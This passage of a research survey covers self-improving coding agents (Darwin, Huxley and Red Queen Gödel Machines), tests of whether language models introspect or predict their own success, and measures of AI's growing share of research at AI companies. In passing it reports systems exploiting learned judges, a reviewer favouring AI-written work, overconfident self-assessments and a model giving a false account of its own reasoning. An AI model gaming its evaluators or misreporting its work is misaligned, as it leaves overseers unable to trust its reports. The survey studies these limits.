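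Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two ablations, which are versions with one component removed. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents never improved the editing. Progress was good at first but soon levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad edit made later improvements harder.

Neither ablation removes the agents' access to information about themselves. In the first, a fixed agent edits other agents' code, so it relies on knowledge of another system. The full version did better, but its later agents also had better tools, so they may have written better edits because they were better programmers. To measure what self-knowledge adds, researchers could hide the logs in step 2 or replace them with the logs of an unrelated agent.

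The agents on SWE-bench developed their edits using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the edits also helped other language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the problems in the best scaffold, compared with 19 per cent in the original, and OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23 to 33 per cent. This suggests that much of what the agents discovered was good practice for coding agents in general and did not depend on detailed knowledge of one model. But the gain was about four times as large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for o3-mini, so predicting how much an edit will help requires some knowledge of the model inside the scaffold.

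### Why an agent's own score is a poor guide

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Its results give some reason to doubt this, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a general mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. It proposes judging an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure, called clade metaproductivity or CMP, is a pooled success rate:

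CMP = problems solved by the agent and its descendants / problems they attempted

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 problems, and its two children solve 12 and 18 of 60. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. A has the better score, but its clade has solved 60 of 180 problems (33 per cent), while B's has solved 93 (52 per cent), so B is the more promising parent.

The system chooses each parent partly at random, using a method called Thompson sampling (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). For each clade, it draws a success rate at random from the range that the results so far make plausible, then extends the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few test results has a wide range, so its draw can still be the highest.

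CMP estimates how good a starting point an agent is for further edits. The estimate doesn't describe how the agent works. It is kept in the search program, and the agent doesn't need access to it. For a new agent without descendants, the estimate is just the agent's own score. Under certain assumptions, a search with the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of the original Gödel machine, but the true CMP depends on descendants that don't exist yet.

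The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing time. It chooses parent agents differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it can also test an agent on one problem at a time and schedule the creation of new agents separately, which may account for some of the reduction in computing time.

### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

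In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's logs into instructions for the next edit, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts this procedure into the code that the agent can edit. Getting better at coding may also make an agent better at editing itself, so this change matters most for tasks that don't bring that benefit, such as grading mathematical proofs.

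Other systems differ in when they make edits or what they edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves the policy that guides a coding agent's exploration without changing the agent itself. Dream-RSI tests new policies in simulations built from records of its earlier searches. These simulations are a predictive model of part of its own improvement process.

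#### Evaluators that improve along with the agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve as well. Their system develops a coder and a reviewer in the same codebase. For a set period, one reviewer grades all the coders' work, and the search uses these grades, along with ordinary test results, to choose parents. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and scores them on code changes with known verdicts. A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores higher. The system then deletes all records that depend on the old reviewer, so that it never mixes two standards.

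The comparison system used the same kind of search as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with fixed evaluators. Both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and searched with the coder at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model thinks before it answers. These are their success rates on unseen problems from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a basic scaffold | Scaffold from the fixed-evaluator search | Scaffold from the Red Queen search |
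|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The fixed-evaluator scaffold gave no benefit at high effort, so an edit that helps a model under one setting may not help it under another. The Red Queen system led narrowly on Polyglot, by 71.7 to 69.9 per cent, but needed less computation.

Results were mixed on tasks where no program can check the answer. When the two systems used similar resources for search, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the scientific papers written by the Red Queen system and 21.8 per cent of those written by the fixed-evaluator system. On Olympiad-level proofs, the Red Queen system's best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the three graders came from the Red Queen system. Without that grader, the Red Queen agent averaged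 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

#### What the agents can find out about themselves

The comparisons in these studies leave the agents' access to information about themselves in place:

| System | Information available for editing | What the comparison changed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code and the logs of its benchmark attempts | Whether improved agents do the editing, and whether there is an archive |
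| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code; the search program also has the results of its descendants | How the search chooses parents and tests agents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its procedure for producing edits | Whether the agent can edit that procedure |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The shared code and results on training problems, but not on the problems that decide which agents the search favours | Whether the evaluator can improve |

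The final scores also don't measure how good the agents are at improving themselves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement and lists more than a dozen papers from October 2026 alone. A direct test would give the first and last agents of a run the same basic scaffold to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ablation comes close to this test, because it shows how far the original agent gets when it does all the editing.

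### Predicting the effect of each edit

None of these coding agents has to predict what an edit will do before a test measures it. Yang's July 2026 design would require the agent to predict how each change will affect five quantities: the quality of its work, how much it can finish without help, its costs, its risks and the range of tasks it can handle. An external evaluator would then measure the actual effects. The prediction error, ‖Δ̂ − Δ_obs‖, is the distance between the predicted and observed changes. Large or systematic errors would lower confidence in the agent's later proposals and might reduce the number of changes it could try.

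Yang neither built nor tested this system. One weakness of the proposal is that a small prediction error doesn't always mean an agent understands itself. Suppose 18 out of 20 edits have no effect and two raise the solve rate by 10 points. An agent that always predicts no change is wrong by only 1 point on average. Another agent predicts a gain of 10 points for the two good edits and 2 points for each of the others. Its average error is larger, at 1.8 points, even though it correctly identifies the two edits worth trying. The five quantities also have different units, so the size of the combined error depends on how engineers weight them.

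The system would keep a change only if it improved performance on unseen tasks and passed safety checks, whatever the agent had predicted. Good predictions could still save money by showing which edits are worth testing.

Researchers could measure this benefit by giving three versions of an agent the same list of possible edits and the same budget for tests. The first would choose edits at random, the second would follow its own predictions, and the third would use a simple formula fitted to past results, like the nine-number formula from Darzi and colleagues. If the agent's predictions did no better than the formula, an agent that keeps records of its edits would gain nothing from predicting their effects itself.

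### Whether the evaluator is the real limit

A rival explanation is that self-improvement depends mainly on the quality of the external evaluator, however much the agent knows about itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers from July 2026, ranks four kinds of evaluation from most to least reliable:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, do not accept false results.
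- Execution feedback comes from running a program or a test. It is reliable but incomplete, because a faulty program can pass its tests.
- Learned judges are AI models that grade the work. They can be wrong, and a system can learn to exploit their mistakes.
- Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in its own answer, are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

The survey reports that systems with more reliable evaluators tend to show stronger self-improvement, though it presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Its most direct evidence is the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside feedback. The change from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent, and the models increasingly just reworded their answers. A single outside check in the third round restored progress. However, these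 models were only revising their answers, not changing themselves.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improvement systems, 31 of which rely on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of tests. This is consistent with the evaluator explanation, but researchers may also prefer such targets because they make experiments easier to run.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue on logical grounds in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if the same model proposes changes and judges them, a rising score may only mean that the model increasingly agrees with itself. Language models can now produce proposals very easily, so the bottleneck is deciding which ones to keep. A system could do this without people by testing its proposals with experiments or a proof checker.

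The Red Queen experiments offer some direct support, because a better evaluator led to better coders. They also show the danger of self-judgement, since the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. But better evaluation may not explain all of the gains in coding. In the DeepSWE run, 83 per cent of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder directly.

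A model can get worse during training even with a reliable evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment in which a model trained on programming problems with pass-or-fail tests first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. A model can also improve without an external evaluator. In a method called Self-Verified Distillation, a model improved at mathematics, science and coding by training on answers it had checked itself.

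Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, draw a different conclusion from the same dependence on outside tests. They argue that current models are restricted to shallow changes because they cannot reliably predict how useful a change to their own structure would be. On this view, systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on benchmarks partly because they lack a good self-model.

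The two explanations are compatible, because a self-model can make an imperfect evaluator more useful. Suppose one edit in 100 helps, and a test accepts every helpful edit and 5 per cent of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 edits, the test would accept 10 helpful ones and about 50 useless ones. If a self-model filtered the proposals so that one in 10 helped, the test would accept 100 helpful edits and 45 useless ones out of 1,000 filtered edits.

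A self-model can also handle some of the evaluation. Bongard's robot tried out gaits inside its body model, which saved it many physical tests. The Red Queen system's reviewer similarly uses few resources to estimate whether the coder's work is good. Both still need outside evidence to stay accurate. The robot compares its model with its sensor readings, and the Red Queen system checks each new reviewer against known verdicts before it replaces the current one.

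## Tests of what language models know about themselves

The coding agents in the previous section edited their scaffolds without having to predict anything about the language models inside them. Those models may still have learned an implicit self-model during training that a self-improving system could use. Researchers look for one by asking models about themselves and checking the answers.

A model's correct answer about itself doesn't show where the knowledge came from. If GPT-4o states that OpenAI made it, it may be repeating its training data or its instructions. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early set of tasks measuring how much models knew about themselves and their circumstances. Later studies mostly test the narrower question of whether models can introspect, and so have what researchers call privileged access to their own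 internal states.

### The cross-prediction test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) test for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model trained on the first model's behavior. They ask hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of the first model's response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they give the first model the sentence to complete. If it writes "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The model must answer the hypothetical question without first writing out any reasoning.

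At first, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On types of prompt that were not in this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained other models on the same number and mix of examples of that model's behaviour. These are the results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B:

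| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. Llama was not simply better at this kind of task, because it did not predict GPT-4o better than GPT-4o predicted itself. More data would probably not have enabled GPT-4o to match Llama, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

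Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the extra training contained no hypothetical questions. This matters for self-improvement because a self-model that went out of date with every change would be of little use.

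They suggest that the models simulate themselves. The network's early layers would work out the word it would produce, and later layers would extract its second character. Like the puzzle program's simulation of itself, this one could look only a short way ahead, which would explain why the models failed at questions about longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

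The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. The training also did not carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the models improved only at a task that resembled their training. They became no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

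### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o had different training data and may learn in different ways, so each could predict itself better than the other could without any special access to its own states. A model very similar to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

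Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models in their own test, which used no fine-tuning. They measured which of two sentences a model prefers, for example "The keys are here" or "The keys is here", in two ways. They compared the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, which is the direct measure, and they asked the model which sentence is better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. The 21 models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and some differed only in their random starting values.

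On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. More importantly, it was no higher than the correlation with the probabilities of a very similar model. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, gave the same result.

The two studies measure different things. Song and colleagues ask about English, not about the model, so a model could answer from what it has read about grammar without consulting its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues ask about the model's own output and train it to answer. Their models also performed poorly before that training, which is consistent with the negative result. The findings could both be true if models do not consult their own states when asked about grammar but can learn to do so for simple predictions. Researchers would have to repeat the cross-prediction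 test with a nearly identical second model to settle whether similarity explains the advantage.

A model's answers can also be right for reasons that have nothing to do with its internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes another study by Song's group, which tested whether models can report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same text could estimate the temperature just as well.

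Results from 2026 remain divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they respond to inputs and acquire it in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. Both improved substantially, but neither predicted changes in its own answers more accurately than the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

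Self-improvement may not depend on whether models have privileged access to themselves. If a second model can predict a system as well as the system predicts itself, the second can hold the self-model, much as the search program did for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Privileged access would matter most where outside records are scarce or hard to collect, such as just after the system changes.

### Habits that models were trained into

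Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code or of high-risk decisions, none of which included a description of the habit. When they later asked the models about themselves, the models could describe the habit, for example by answering "The code I write is insecure".

Song and colleagues suggest that a model could produce the description by association, because its original training data may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions of having written it. A study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) makes this explanation less likely, at least for some reports. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett's group trained models to weigh several features in a classification problem according to randomly generated weights, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, existing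 text could not have linked them with the right description.

These reports may come from knowledge that the model stored during fine-tuning, without any monitoring of its current activity. Stored knowledge would be enough for self-improvement as long as it stays up to date. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it can. The models in that study learned to misbehave and were then trained further to correct this, and their descriptions of themselves changed accordingly.

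### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text, and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested Claude models this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for "dust", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model responded to a different prompt, in which he explained that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

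A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, named the right concept and wrote coherently. Because the report had to come first, the model could not have inferred the concept by reading its own words. With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials across 50 concepts. None of the public Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not make the model say yes to everything.

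Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its output without leading to a correct report.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's response where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model's reply described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the reply described the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks an output against the activations that came before it, which could help a system find accidental errors in its output.

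#### Whether the model detects an injection or just something odd

Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the models respond to anything unusual. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models often classified these trials as injections too. When the options were a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose no manipulation. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey had used.

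A general ability to detect that something is unusual would not explain how a model names the right concept, although the injection also makes the model more likely to produce that word. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own state, for example as "my activations were altered". A simple rule that reports an alteration whenever the activations exceed some size could pass the detection test without such a representation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection, so researchers also need evidence about how the model produces them.

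*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy one such test can be. The researchers altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. The finished version of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations reached 99.1 per cent. It had already reached 98.3 per cent early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier found the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report it without any wider view of its own processing. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the alteration a few layers later.

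Training helps here, as it did in the cross-prediction test. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which light fine-tuning raised detection of injections to up to 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms, and the models named 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in the training. It is unclear whether such training brings out a general ability or adds a narrow one. Even a narrow ability could be useful to a self-improving system if it reliably detected faults.

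### How much of its activity a model can report

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of its own activity a language model can monitor. It adapts neurofeedback, a method in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change the score. The researchers choose one direction in the model's activation space and label each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for it fall along that direction. They then show the model a series of these labeled sentences and ask it to label a new one.

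The models did best when the direction separated moral from immoral behaviour. They also did better with directions along which the activations varied more. In every case, they fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can report only a small part of its activity, which they call its "metacognitive space".

In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, partly using an internal mechanism that responds to sums near 92. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation did not match what had happened inside the network. On another calculation, its explanation did match.

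The metacognitive space may be even smaller than measured. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the words of the sentences, and these predicted labels for the directions of greatest variation at least as well as the models did. They also recomputed the moral direction from shuffled moral labels, which removed its connection to morality. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. The models had probably predicted labels for the original moral direction by recognising moral sentences, which doesn't require knowledge of their own activations.

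Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations, for example by writing a sentence that matches a given label. Aoki and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which models had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score computed from their activations, without knowing what the score measured. When the score reflected how positive the activations were, positivity rose over the turns whether the feedback rewarded it, penalised it or was random. Across four models and three datasets, they found only small and inconsistent signs of control.

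### Predicting which tasks a model will pass

A self-improving system might benefit more from knowing what it can do than from knowing its activations. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they went on to solve than to the ones they failed.

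In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and a model could solve about half of the jobs. A model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Both models continued to overestimate their chances of success.

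Working on a task did not reliably improve the models' predictions of whether they would succeed. In a third experiment, the models estimated their chance of success after each step of a longer software task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only four of the ten models were clearly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

#### Results from the second half of 2026

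Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model could predict which mathematical problems it would solve. In August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, and give its estimate for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or the wording was faulty. The estimates for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7 per cent, but the model resolved only nine, or 10.3 per cent.

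| Stated chance of success | Problems | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The stated chances were far too high, but they helped to rank the problems. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved one had the higher stated chance about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75 per cent included four of the nine resolved problems, whereas a random 17 would include fewer than two on average. These figures are uncertain because only nine problems were resolved, and five of those came from two groups of closely related problems.

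Other recent studies also find overconfidence, but to very different degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks. The estimates were too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence in the highest range, averaging about 98 per cent, but was right about 82 per cent of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to accurate in the standard version of that test. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks better when they had more information, but hardly better when they reasoned more.

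### Which self-knowledge would help a system improve itself

Knowing its success rate would help a system decide which problems to practise on and when to ask for help. Of the abilities that self-improvement could use, this is the best tested. A program outside the model can partly correct overconfidence. If only a tenth of the tasks that the model gives a 60 per cent chance of success turn out well, the program can record the results and replace 60 with 10. It cannot correct a poor ranking as easily, so the models' ability to rank tasks is the more valuable finding. But ranking may not require privileged access. Khaitan and colleagues did not test whether another model could have ranked the conjectures equally well. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study of models at the level of GPT-3, which found mixed but generally positive evidence that models predict their own knowledge better than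 others do.

Language models have a harder time finding their own errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged their own finished work, and one based on Google's Gemini predicted a success rate of 77 per cent when the actual rate was 22 per cent. Prompting the agents to be more critical reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, review studies in which models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Some models could not correct an error even when researchers showed them where it was, so finding a mistake and fixing it are separate skills.

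A system that edits itself also has to trace an error to its cause. If a coding agent keeps missing bugs that involve time zones, the cause could be a search tool that skips certain files, a misleading instruction in its prompt or a gap in what the model learned. The agent can inspect the tool and the prompt, but it would have to know something about its own weights or activations to find the gap. Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, so the model's own explanation may be unreliable. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is more encouraging, but it concerns a single word that the researcher inserted.

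Researchers have hardly tested whether a model can predict how further training or another change would alter it, although self-improvement needs this ability most directly. *Would this change your answer?* comes close, but it covers edits to the prompt, not to the model. In the studies of trained habits, and in the test in which GPT-4o learned from Claude's responses, researchers asked about the model's behaviour only after training. For a direct test, they could tell a model that it is about to train on 1,000 security bugs and ask how its solve rate and other behaviour will change. They would then train the model and compare its forecast with those of a second model and of a formula fitted to earlier training runs.

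Training a model to predict its own behaviour could change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own tendency to agree with what people tell them. The models became much better at this, but the fine-tuning also changed the tendency. A model could therefore predict its old behaviour well and still be wrong about its present behaviour, so researchers have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training.

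None of these studies shows that self-knowledge causes improvement, because no model in them uses what it knows about itself to change its own code or weights. Barkan's job offers come closest, since the models had to act on their predictions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more by turning down work, but it did not get better at the work it accepted.

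## What AI development in companies shows

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, including in the training that sets the new models' weights. This is the closest existing case of a general AI helping to improve itself. It is harder to interpret than an experiment because many people take part and the companies publish only some of what they measure.

### How much of the work AI does

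Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic had its own models rate the work. Models can greatly overrate their own work, but a rater that did so equally in both months would have inflated both figures, so overrating alone probably doesn't explain so large a rise.

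Claude writes a much larger share of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, and in an October securities filing the company put it at over 90 per cent for September. These shares don't show how much faster research goes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

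Counts of working hours have a similar weakness. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Claude agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's researchers ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not how much human work they replaced.

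OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company believes it now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

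### Whether the models are improving faster

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from its own codebase. It gave the loss as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step.

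In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year at first and then by about 14 per cent a year.

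AI assistance could have caused the change, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved those problems, applied two years of human research at once and had computing power to spare. The measurement may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the set of unseen code was small.

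Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from rewards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) raises the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve falls over time too. Broader capability indices do not show the sudden change seen in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

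METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

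Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, also links the industry's 2024 acceleration to reasoning models. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept progress fast since then.

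If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute grows as before, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the increase in labour. Labour must therefore increase four to nine times.
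3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate for today to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's result, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was inadequate and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's overall judgement, however, may be too cautious. In August it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*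 (2026).

### Who holds the model of the system being improved

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, it might have done so by programming quickly, without any special knowledge of itself. Improving a model involves describing the system, predicting what a change would do, making the change and checking the result. Staff, tools and AI each do some of these jobs.

In AI development, AI has taken over the job of making changes more completely than any other. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, although a training program adjusts the weights. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

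The description of the system is spread across several sources. The code describes the training procedure, and agents can read it as easily as staff can. People increasingly struggle to keep up with the agents' output. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Fortune reports that several teams at OpenAI no longer hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. To do this, agents must be able to find out how parts of the company's systems work, so staff no longer hold all the practical knowledge.

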